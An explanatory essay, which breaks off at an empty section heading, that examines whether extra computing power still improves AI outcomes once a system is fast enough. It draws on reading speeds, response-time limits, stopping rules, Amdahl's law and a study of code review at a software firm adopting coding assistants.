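# Does more computing power keep improving AI outcomes once a system is fast enough for its task?

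## What more computing power can be spent on

Developers use computing power to make an AI model, and they or their customers use more each time the model runs. Extra computing power can finish the same work sooner, or it can do better or harder work, and these two benefits are easy to confuse. According to an argument older than today's language models, extra computing power adds little once a system is fast enough for its task, because human decisions and real-world delays then determine how quickly the work gets done.

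A coding assistant is a language model that can search a codebase, edit files and run tests. Language models handle text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, the blogger Sean Goedecke put the standard speed of two leading coding models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at 65 tokens a second. That is nearly 50 words a second, and most people read about four, so the assistant already writes much faster than a programmer can read. Suppose its provider now gives it ten times the computing power.

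### Four ways to spend it

The provider could use more computing power to reduce latency, the time from a request to the response, while delivering the same answer. Companies already sell lower latency as a product. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs some Claude models up to 2.5 times faster, at a higher price per token and with unchanged quality. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* described a new service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed, or up to 750 tokens a second, on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras.

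Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or, for a language model in use, roughly in tokens. A faster service produces the same tokens with about the same arithmetic in less time, by using quicker hardware or more of it. Using a smaller model can also make a service faster, but may change the answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, which Goedecke called notably less capable than the full GPT-5.3-Codex.

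When a model writes faster, the whole job speeds up by a smaller factor. In its Codex-Spark announcement, OpenAI estimated the duration of a coding task by adding the time spent writing output, processing input and running tools such as test runners to the network delay. Faster writing shortens only the first of these. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* reports a start-to-finish speed-up of 5.6 times in the company's test of its own product on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office and professional tasks.

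The provider could instead let the assistant work longer on each answer, which takes more inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. The assistant might reason at greater length before it edits anything, look through more files, or test its fix and try again. Customers can already adjust this. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting with five levels, from "low" to "max", that changes how many tokens the model uses for reasoning, tool use and the reply itself. For Claude Fable 5.2, a model for demanding work, Anthropic advises customers to start at "high", which already gives most of the gain, and warns that "max" is slower and more expensive and often adds only a little.

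*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 5 million tokens for each question of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with the published limit of 64,000. Scores rose substantially with the larger budgets. Letting a model work longer usually makes the programmer wait longer, whereas a fast mode shortens the wait.

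The tenfold increase could also be used to run more copies of the assistant at once. This raises throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time, even if no single copy runs faster. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature that lets one coding session run tens to hundreds of assistants in parallel. They can divide up a change that touches hundreds of files, so that the programmer gets the same work sooner. They can also try different fixes for the same bug, which may improve the work itself if the programmer keeps the best one. Choosing the best fix requires an easy way to tell good attempts from bad ones, such as a test suite. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks in which the model acts step by step on a persistent environment, as a coding assistant does.

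Finally, the provider could train a larger model. Training compute is the calculation used to make a model, before the programmer starts using it. A larger model does more arithmetic for every token, so other things being equal it runs slower and costs more to use. Developers can avoid some of that by training a small model for longer instead. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites Qwen2-0.5B, a small model whose developers trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times what a standard rule for balancing model size against data recommends. Developers pay for the extra training only once, so it makes most sense when many people will use the model. The supply of useful text limits how much extra training developers can do.

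Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares more training to giving staff more years to learn their trade, and more inference to giving them more time for each task. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the simple hypothesis that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. The two also overlap. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that a laboratory can run its models at length for customers or within its own training programme, where inference compute helps to make the next model.

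### Returns per doubling and returns per unit

Compute has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less than the one before. People also use the phrase to mean that each doubling of compute adds less than the last. The same data can show diminishing returns per unit and constant returns per doubling.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found that ten times the computing power was associated with about 242 more points on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by their results. At that rate, doubling the computing power corresponds to 242 × log₁₀ 2, or about 73 points. The table applies this average to a program that starts with one unit of computing power.

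| Compute used | Total gain (Elo points) | Gain from the latest doubling | Gain per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 4 | 146 | 73 | 36 |
| 8 | 219 | 73 | 18 |
| 16 | 291 | 73 | 9 |

Each doubling of compute adds the same gain, about 73 points, but takes twice as many new units of compute as the doubling before, so the gain per unit halves each time. The total gain is 242 log₁₀ C, where C is the compute relative to the start. The slope of that curve is about 105/C, which keeps falling as C grows but never reaches zero.

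These results form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by a fixed factor. On an ordinary axis, they flatten out. Ord complained in the Forethought essay that many readers had taken such straight lines, in OpenAI's charts for its reasoning model o1, as a sign of healthy progress, when they meant that costs had to rise exponentially to keep the gains constant.

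Which column matters depends on the price of compute. A customer who pays a fixed price per token should care about the gain per unit. A laboratory whose budget buys twice as much compute every few years should care about the gain per doubling, since it gets the next doubling at no extra cost. Thompson and colleagues argued that this is why the long exponential improvement of computer chips mattered so much, and why progress becomes harder to afford as that improvement slows.

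Diminishing returns differ from a plateau, which is a stretch of the curve where more compute brings almost no measured gain under the method used. Another method may keep improving from the same point. In Ord's illustration, earlier systems level off at 40% on a test and a new one levels off at 80%, so the first plateau came from the systems rather than the test. Some plateaus come from the measurement. If an evaluator stops every attempt after a set number of turns, the curve will be flat beyond that point, and McFadyen and colleagues caution against reading such a curve as a limit of the model.

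A ceiling is the best result that the task or its scoring allows, however much compute is used. On a test marked in percent, the ceiling is 100%, which is enough to make the curve of scores against compute S-shaped if the tester covers a wide enough range of compute. The results Ord examined looked roughly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%, and bent outside that range. If the programmer's bug has a one-line fix and the assistant has found it, more compute can't improve the fix, though it might help with the next bug.

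### From compute to value

The programmer doesn't want compute, or even a high test score. Several links lie between the provider's tenfold and anything that a person would pay for. More training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, which researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws. Lower error tends to raise test scores, and models with higher test scores tend to finish more real tasks. A finished task then has value if somebody uses the result. (Inference compute enters the chain later. It leaves the trained model as it was and acts on scores and finished tasks directly.)

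Gains in finished jobs can grow even as reductions in the error rate shrink. If a job has 100 steps, any single mistake spoils the result, and mistakes strike each step independently, then an assistant with a 4% error rate per step completes the job 2% of the time. Halving the error rate to 2%, then 1%, then 0.5% raises the completion rate to 13%, 37% and 61%. Each halving removes half as much error as the one before, yet the second and third each add about twice as many finished jobs as the first. Mistakes do less damage in real jobs, because an assistant can notice and repair them, but the example shows that the error rate alone can't tell us how many jobs get finished.

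Value also doesn't rise evenly with score. In January 2025 Ord noted in the Forethought essay that OpenAI's o3 model, in its most expensive configuration, did very well on a set of visual puzzles but cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. The high score had hardly any economic value at the time. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the opposite possibility, a threshold where a single $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't. Returns in score might be logarithmic all the way up to that point, yet the value would arrive all at once. That essay leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

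Value also depends on people adopting the system, which takes additional time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise at deployment, many causal steps after capability. In slides published by the World Bank, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan assigned a different measure to each stage: benchmarks for models, uplift studies (which compare people working with and without the tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the changes that follow. According to his figures, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

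### The argument in four premises

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an early version of the argument in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium in 2008. He was responding to people who expected a smarter-than-human machine to transform science within days. Kelly argued that experiments on living things take years, months or at least days, and that thinking can't speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argued that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

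In *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, Nakamura (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding assistants. Nakamura compares a new Cerebras machine that writes 4,400 tokens a second with a debugging story from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Torvalds, working with an AI, needed 24 debugging patches and 18 system restarts to find a one-line fix, and generating text faster would not have shortened the restarts.

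Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each task has a speed threshold, a speed beyond which doing the same work faster adds almost nothing.
2. Past that threshold, human and real-world delays take up most of the time.
3. AI cannot shorten or remove those delays.
4. Extra compute buys only speed.

From these it follows that extra compute adds little once the system has passed the threshold.

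Premises 1 and 2 are about particular tasks, so anyone who can time a task and judge what its result is worth can check them case by case. Premise 3 is harder to check because it concerns how AI could change the surrounding process, as well as how that process runs today.

Premise 4 is the one people most often leave unstated. The first three premises support the conclusion that a faster assistant won't help much, and Nakamura's point about tokens per second requires only those three. A conclusion about compute also requires premise 4, that compute provides nothing besides speed. Kelly grants the machine superior intelligence as well as speed. In place of premise 4, he relies on the stronger claim that better thinking cannot substitute for data nobody has collected yet.

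Premise 4 implies that the programmer would get the same code sooner however the provider used ten times as much computing power. The provider could spend it on longer work on each answer, more copies, a larger model or a fast mode.

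## What it means for a system to be fast enough

Whether a task has a speed threshold depends on how much value an answer loses by arriving late. Let V(d) be the value of an answer that arrives after a delay d. If the answer itself stays the same, a speed-up can add at most V(0) − V(d), where d is the current delay. The system has reached its speed threshold once that difference is smaller than a stated small amount, such as 1% of V(0).

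Whether a system is fast enough depends partly on how large a loss people will accept. Two engineers can agree on every fact about a task and still reach different answers, because one accepts a loss of 1% and the other doesn't.

### How value falls with delay

In a control loop, a controller reads its sensors, sends a command and starts again, often many times a second. The simplest model is a hard deadline, where a command has full value if it arrives in time for the next cycle and no value if it arrives later. Under this model, if a drone needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, a controller that takes 15 milliseconds is fast enough, and one that takes 5 is no better.

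Real control is a little more forgiving, since a late command may still do some good. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in simulations that include driving and flying a quadrotor. While a model computes, the simulation advances by the model's measured response time and the vehicle keeps carrying out its previous command, so a slow model acts on outdated information. One small model typically took 104 milliseconds to respond and another took 321. At 30 metres a second, a car travels about 3 metres in the shorter time and nearly 10 in the longer one.

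A person waiting for an answer usually loses a little with every second. Suppose a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, or about 1.7 cents a second, and the programmer can do nothing else while waiting. If we ignore losses below 1% of the answer's value, a system is fast enough when it delivers a $5 answer within three seconds or a $50 answer within 30 seconds.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, separate tasks in a similar way. For mathematics and code generation, they let the reward depend only on the quality of the output. For tasks in a changing environment, the reward depends on the action and on the state of the world when the action takes effect. Their examples include contests in which the faster side wins, where the threshold also depends on the rivals. Code generation belongs in the delay-tolerant group if we consider only the code, which is no worse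 for arriving late, but the programmer waiting for it still loses 1.7 cents a second.

Some delays are too short for anyone to notice, so a response starts to lose value only when the delay is long enough to perceive. If a text editor shows each letter 20 milliseconds after the keystroke, cutting the delay to 2 milliseconds doesn't help the user. A phone call to a voice assistant can combine all of these patterns. The caller doesn't notice the first few milliseconds of silence, grows impatient over the next few seconds and eventually hangs up.

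### What people can notice, follow and read

Interface designers have worked with limits on response time for decades. Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, listed 17 kinds of computer response and estimated an acceptable delay for each. A key press should get a response within 0.1 seconds and a routine request within two seconds, while loading the programs for a work session could take 15 seconds, or at worst a minute. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen popularised a shorter list, which he restated in *Time Scales of UX* (2024). Below 0.1 seconds a response feels instantaneous, below one second it doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds the user's attention drifts and they have to work out where they were. Nielsen added that most AI systems at the time missed the one-second limit.

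There is less evidence for these numbers than their fame suggests. Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, called them "the best calculated guesses" and asked for tests on practised users doing real work. A sceptical literature review in the Web Performance Calendar, a series of articles by web engineers, reported that the field keeps citing the same two authors, Miller and Nielsen. Researchers have tested the shortest limit, 0.1 seconds, more directly. Forch and colleagues (2017) found that people using a mouse began to notice a delay at 65 milliseconds on average, with a range from 34 to 137. So 0.1 seconds is roughly right, but the threshold varied about fourfold between participants.

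Miller also argued that efficiency falls in sudden steps as delays grow. Once users have turned to something else, a ten-second wait may be no better than one of a minute or even five. This is why the definition above compares the present delay with an instant answer. A company that cuts a wait from five minutes to one might see no benefit and decide that its system was already fast enough, even though a cut to two seconds would have changed how people worked.

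The timing of a delay matters too. According to Miller, people organise their work into clumps and tolerate a wait much better after finishing a clump than in the middle of one. If that is right, a five-minute wait while a coding assistant does a job the programmer has completely handed over can do less harm than a five-second pause in the middle of an edit.

People answer each other much faster than most computers answer them. Stivers and colleagues, in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), compared conversations in ten languages and found that the silence between turns was short in all of them, with each language's average within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the mean gap after a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A later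 study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 milliseconds.

People in conversation usually reply about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops talking. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that finding a word takes more than 600 milliseconds, so listeners prepare their reply while the other person is still talking. A voice assistant that starts computing only when the question ends would have to do all of this work within 200 milliseconds to match them. But people tolerate longer gaps, and Miller thought that a silence becomes embarrassing only after about four seconds. An assistant therefore has to be much faster to feel like a person than to keep a caller on the line.

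For written answers, the natural limit is reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. Older sources often give 300 as the norm, partly because they relied on studies that used short, easy passages and capable students. Reading speed depends largely on eye movements. The eyes stop about four times a second and take in seven or eight letters each time, which works out to roughly 280 words a minute.

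At three quarters of a word per token, the average person reads about 5.3 tokens a second. *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest reading with comprehension that researchers have confirmed in a laboratory at no more than 800 words a minute, or about 18 tokens a second. The readers used a display that flashes one word after another at the same spot.

Current models write several times faster. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at 54 tokens a second (*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*) and GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 73 (*Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*). Cerebras (2026) claims that the CS-4, the machine behind Nakamura's essay, runs the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens a second.

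| | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult reading non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 |
| Fastest confirmed reading with comprehension | 800 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard service | 2,430 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service | 3,285 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | 33,750 | 750 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | 198,000 | 4,400 |

The standard services have long been fast enough for people who read every word as it appears, so Ultrafast mode doesn't help them read. People who skim or jump to the conclusion do benefit from faster output.

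A reasoning model, however, writes reasoning tokens before its answer, and the user has to wait for them regardless of reading speed. Artificial Analysis' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much that wait depends on the effort setting. The times per task in the table are calculated from the average number of tokens the model used on the company's benchmark tasks and its output speed.

| Effort setting | Wait before the answer begins | Writing time per benchmark task | Score on the company's index |
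|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1.2 s | – | 28 |
| Low | 3.7 s | 69 s | 33 |
| Medium | 5.1 s | 134 s | 39 |
| High | 17 s | 205 s | 42 |
| Extra high | 36 s | 288 s | 44 |
| Max | 130 s | 399 s | 47 |

With no reasoning, the model narrowly misses Nielsen's one-second limit. At the "high" reasoning setting and above, it also misses the ten-second limit, so the wait before it answers is too long to hold the reader's attention. Once it starts to answer, it produces text more than ten times faster than the reader reads.

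### When to stop computing

So far, speed has affected only when the answer arrives. The effort settings show that a system can also take longer to produce a better answer. Whether it is fast enough then depends on how long it should work on the answer, a question computer scientists studied well before language models.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns an answer whenever a user interrupts it, generally a better one the longer it has run. A route planner, for example, might find some route in a millisecond and then keep shortening it. Dean and Boddy described such a procedure by its performance profile, a curve of the answer's expected quality against running time. The last two columns of the table above are a rough performance profile for GPT-5.6 Sol.

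Shlomo Zilberstein, in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), distinguished these interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which need a time budget in advance and may have no useful result if stopped early. A model with an effort setting is closer to a contract algorithm, because the customer chooses the setting before the run. An engineer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with doubled budgets (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and keeping the last finished answer. If the user interrupts just before the run with budget 8 ends, almost 15 units of time have passed and the last finished answer came from the run with budget 4. The user never waits more than four times as long for an answer as they would have with the right budget from the start.

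To decide when to stop computing, a system needs an estimate of each computation's value in addition to a performance profile. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out this value in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) by treating each computation as an action. The value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss from the extra delay. The system should stop and act when no available computation has a positive value.

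Suppose the coding assistant has a fix that works with probability 0.8, and a test would show for certain whether it works. If the first fix fails, the assistant can switch to a second, which in that case works with probability 0.6. Submitting the first fix untested succeeds 80% of the time. Testing first succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of the time, so the test is worth running if the harm from the delay is less than 12% of the value of a working fix. If the assistant had no second fix and would submit the first one anyway, the test couldn't change the decision and would have no value, however quick it was.

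Deciding when to stop is hard because the system must estimate the gain from more computation before doing it. Russell and Wefald's practical methods mostly looked one step ahead, which makes a system stop too soon when several steps together would help but no single step would. Developers can also learn stopping rules from records of long agent runs.

We can apply the rule to the table. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from "medium" to "high" buys 3 points on the index for 71 seconds, or about 2.5 points a minute. The two steps beyond that buy roughly 1.5 points a minute each. A customer for whom a minute of waiting costs as much as 2 points should therefore stop at "high" and wait 205 seconds. Now suppose that the same customer switches to Ultrafast mode and gets the full factor of 14 that OpenAI advertises. Every step up to "max" now buys more than 20 points a minute, so the customer should choose "max",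 and the task takes about 28 seconds. The faster service gives this customer a better answer as well as an earlier one. (The calculation leaves out the time that tools take, and it assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale.)

### A worked example

A simple model shows how the threshold behaves. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, and that after time t a system of speed s has an answer of quality

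q(t) = 1 − exp(−st/τ).

Here τ is the time that a system of speed 1 needs to reach a quality of about 63%, so harder tasks have a larger τ. Each unit of delay costs c, which makes the net value 1 − exp(−st/τ) − ct. The system should stop when the gain from another moment of work, (s/τ) exp(−st/τ), has fallen to c. This happens at

t* = (τ/s) ln(s/cτ).

If we put t* back into the net value, the best that the system can achieve is

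1 − (cτ/s)(1 + ln(s/cτ)).

Let cτ = 0.1, so that a delay of τ costs a tenth of what a perfect answer is worth.

| Speed s | Best stopping time (in units of τ) | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.230 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.944 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 0.0092 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The first tenfold increase in speed adds 0.274 to the net value, the next adds 0.048 and the last adds only 0.007. The gains shrink but never stop. Delivering the same answer sooner can recover at most the value lost to delay, so a system is fast enough once the figure in that column falls below whatever loss one chooses to ignore. This happens at a speed of about 9 if that limit is 5%, about 65 if it is 1%, and about 910 if it is 0.1%.

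The threshold also depends on the task. Net value depends on speed only through the ratio s/cτ, so if the task needs ten times as much work, or if each unit of delay loses ten times as much value, every threshold rises tenfold. For a system of speed 100 that was past the 1% threshold, net value then falls from 0.992 to 0.944, and the system needs a speed of about 650 to pass the threshold again. People tend to give harder problems to better systems, so a system that was fast enough last year may be too slow for this year's work.

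The gain in the table comes partly from earlier answers and partly from more work on each answer. If the system did exactly the same work at speed 10 as at speed 1, its net value would rise from 0.670 to 0.877. The remaining rise to 0.944 comes from working further on the answer, since each unit of work adds less delay at the higher speed. This extra work accounts for about a quarter of the gain at the first step and about a tenth at the last, where the answer is already almost perfect.

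These shares depend on the assumption that quality has a ceiling. Suppose instead that quality grows with the logarithm of the work done, as the chess ratings did, so that the net value is a·ln(st/τ) − ct for some constant a. The best stopping time is then a/c at any speed, so a faster system should run for as long as a slower one and use all its extra speed to do more work. Every tenfold increase in speed adds about 2.3a to the net value. Any fixed piece of work still has a speed threshold, but the best amount of work grows with speed, so the threshold rises too. Premise 1 can therefore be true of each piece of work while extra compute keeps adding value.

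### When another program reads the answer

When a system's output goes to another program, such as a compiler, the limits of human patience and a reading speed of 238 words a minute don't apply. Defining "fast enough" as "faster than a person can read" would therefore be meaningless here. A definition based on value still works, as long as we can say who or what is waiting for the final result.

The coding assistant might write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code that go straight to a compiler, while the programmer only checks whether the program works. The writing takes a little over six minutes at GPT-6 Astra's 54 tokens a second, 27 seconds at 750 tokens a second, and under five seconds at 4,400. With the earlier figures of $60 an hour and a result worth $50, the programmer can ignore a delay of up to 30 seconds, so the threshold is about 670 tokens a second, more than 100 times the average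 reading speed. Ultrafast mode is just above this threshold, and the standard services are far below it.

Chains of small decisions lower the limit further. Programs often need to sort a message, choose a tool or check whether a step has finished. If a person is waiting for the result of 50 such decisions in a row and will stay attentive for ten seconds, each decision can take only 0.2 seconds. Chen and colleagues tested specialised decision models, which return probabilities for a list of options without writing any text. OpenAI's Decisions API took a median of 140 milliseconds per decision and would finish the chain in 7 seconds, while Jev took 321 milliseconds and would need 16 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning took 1.2 seconds to produce its first token, so it would need a minute.

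Speed alone doesn't make a chain of decisions succeed. In Chen and colleagues' longer tasks, where each decision affects the next, the four small decision models reached the goal in at most 3.1% of attempts, compared with 32.9% for Gemma-4-31B, a larger general-purpose language model. These fast models did much better on one-off decisions, where Jev got 72.6% right and Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model in the comparison, got 81.1%.

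If nothing is waiting for a result, delay does no harm and almost any speed is enough. A program that sorts yesterday's log files before the office opens is just as useful if it finishes at five in the morning as at four. OpenAI describes a research team that used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and says that Ultrafast mode is making several rounds possible within a working day. This is the company's account of its own product, without measurements, but it fits Miller's point about steps. Finishing an overnight run at three in the morning instead of six would not have helped the researchers, who benefit once a run is short enough for them to start another before going home.

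Sean Lie, the chief technology officer of Cerebras, says in the company's announcement of the CS-4 that a thirtyfold speed-up leaves room for over ten times as much reasoning, checking or tool use in the same time. A program that uses the machine this way delivers its answer no sooner than before. The customer's gain then depends on how much the extra work improves the answer, which can't be determined from a speed threshold.

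## How human review and slow tools limit the gain from faster AI

Some steps of a coding job take just as long however fast the model writes. The assistant waits for the test suite to run, and a programmer then reads the change and decides whether to accept it. Under premise 2, steps like these take up most of the time once the model is fast enough, and under premise 3, AI can't shorten them.

### Amdahl's law

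In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors would not speed up every program. Some parts of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors don't speed up those parts. The same limit applies whenever only part of a process gets faster.

Let a job take one unit of time, and let f be the share of that time that becomes s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, while the faster part now takes f/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by

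S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f), the most that speeding up that part can achieve.

Suppose a coding job takes 100 minutes, of which the model takes 60, the tools 25 and the programmer's review 15. Then f, the model's share of the total time, is 0.6.

| Speed of the model | Model (min) | Tools (min) | Review (min) | Total (min) | Speed-up of the job |
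|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 70 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 6 | 25 | 15 | 46 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 40.6 | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 2.5 |

Making the model ten times faster achieves most of the possible gain. After that, another tenfold speedup would save only 5.4 minutes, whereas making the tools twice as fast would save 12.5 minutes.

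The share f differs a lot between jobs. In the Cerebras test on office tasks, a service with up to 14 times the standard speed finished the work 5.6 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, the model must have taken at least 88% of the original time, so an even faster model could still have helped. The share was presumably much lower in Torvalds' debugging session, which involved 18 restarts.

The formula assumes that the steps run one after another and that the amount of work stays the same. An assistant that keeps writing while its tests run can do somewhat better than the table shows.

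### Tools built for human speed

According to Computer Weekly (2026), Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026 that human developers rarely worry about how long a C compiler takes to start, but that such delays become serious for AI agents, which work far faster than people. If a compiler takes half a second to start, a programmer who runs it 20 times a day loses ten seconds, while an agent that runs it 1,000 times loses more than eight minutes.

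According to a widely repeated estimate from Dean's appearance, even an infinitely fast model would bring only a two- to threefold gain with today's tools. Neither Computer Weekly nor a second press report, *What’s coming next for LLMs and AI agents?* (2026), includes that figure, so it deserves less weight than his remarks about compilers. It is at least plausible, since under Amdahl's law it would mean that the model takes between half and two thirds of the total time.

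Models may soon be fast enough to test the estimate. Dally said he could see Nvidia running relatively big models at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second, at least 150 times the standard speed of the coding models above. At that speed, the 60 minutes of model time in the example would shrink to less than half a minute, and tools and review would take up nearly all of the remaining 40 minutes.

But a compiler's slow start is an engineering choice that engineers can change. The second report quotes Dean as saying that "we're going to need to start to reengineer the tools", and both reports say that this work has begun for coding tools. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same case in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. He expects AI to use software built for people, including Excel, Photoshop, databases and chip-design software, and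 wants all of it to run much faster. Nvidia sells the hardware for this, so Huang has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but faster tools do shorten the job in the example. If they also become five times faster, the job takes 26 minutes and the overall speed-up rises from 2.17 to 3.8. The programmer's 15 minutes of review then take up more than half of that time.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

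Amdahl's law describes a single job. When a software team handles a stream of jobs, a slow step can cause longer delays because work queues up in front of it.

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and its developers write 60. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, a change spends an average of 1/(100 − 60) of a week waiting for and going through review, or one hour of a 40-hour week. If AI lets the developers write 95 changes a week, the team finishes more work, but the average time rises to 1/(100 − 95) of a week, or eight hours. If the developers write more than 100 changes a week, the backlog keeps growing, and writing faster doesn't increase the number of changes the team finishes.

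In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm that ran into this problem. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges it. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit token use, which makes it an unusually favourable case for AI.

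The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for the whole increase. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker effects. The developers don't seem to have raised their output by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

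Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because there were more active developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The way the firm checked its code also changed.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
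| Automated review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged in the end | 91% | 85% |

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that most of the gain in output per developer depended on lighter checking. The share of pull requests with written human comments nearly halved while the total tripled, so the number with comments grew about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers. If the firm had still required comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they actually did, the total could have grown only 1.7-fold, and output per developer by about an eighth instead of doubling. The firm might have found other ways to cope, such as giving developers more time for review.

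The researchers also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or rejection. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the delay came from reviewers' limited time rather than from poor code. But the comparison wasn't controlled, and developers may use AI for changes that are harder to judge.

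He and his colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Neither figure is a good measure of quality. A merge rate means something different once an AI does most of the reviewing, and few developers will reverse a change because it made the code a little harder to maintain.

How much review held the firm back is also hard to tell, because the review trends come from a single company over time, with no similar company that had unlimited reviewers for comparison. The researchers also deliberately left the effects of lighter review in their estimate of the gain from AI, since lighter review was part of how the firm adopted it. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of faster writing from the benefit of less careful reading. It supports premise 2, because the load moved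 to people as writing got faster, but it counts against premise 3, because the firm then took much of that load off them.

The study also found that the firm's monthly bill for Claude Code, its main coding assistant, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold over the same months. If we take spending as a rough stand-in for inference compute, each doubling of compute came with about 13% more pull requests. Slow review can only partly explain why pull requests rose so much less than spending, since the changes also grew larger and some of the money may have bought better work that a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

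Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a wider gap between writing software and delivering it. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If the two figures describe the same developers, Amdahl's law would predict this gap if writing code made up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Review could be part of the rest, along with testing, design and deciding what to build. Developers might also put more changes into each release, or write code that nobody intends to release. Much of the extra code doesn't lead to extra releases, but these figures don't measure how much of it was delayed by review.

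### Organisations change slowly too

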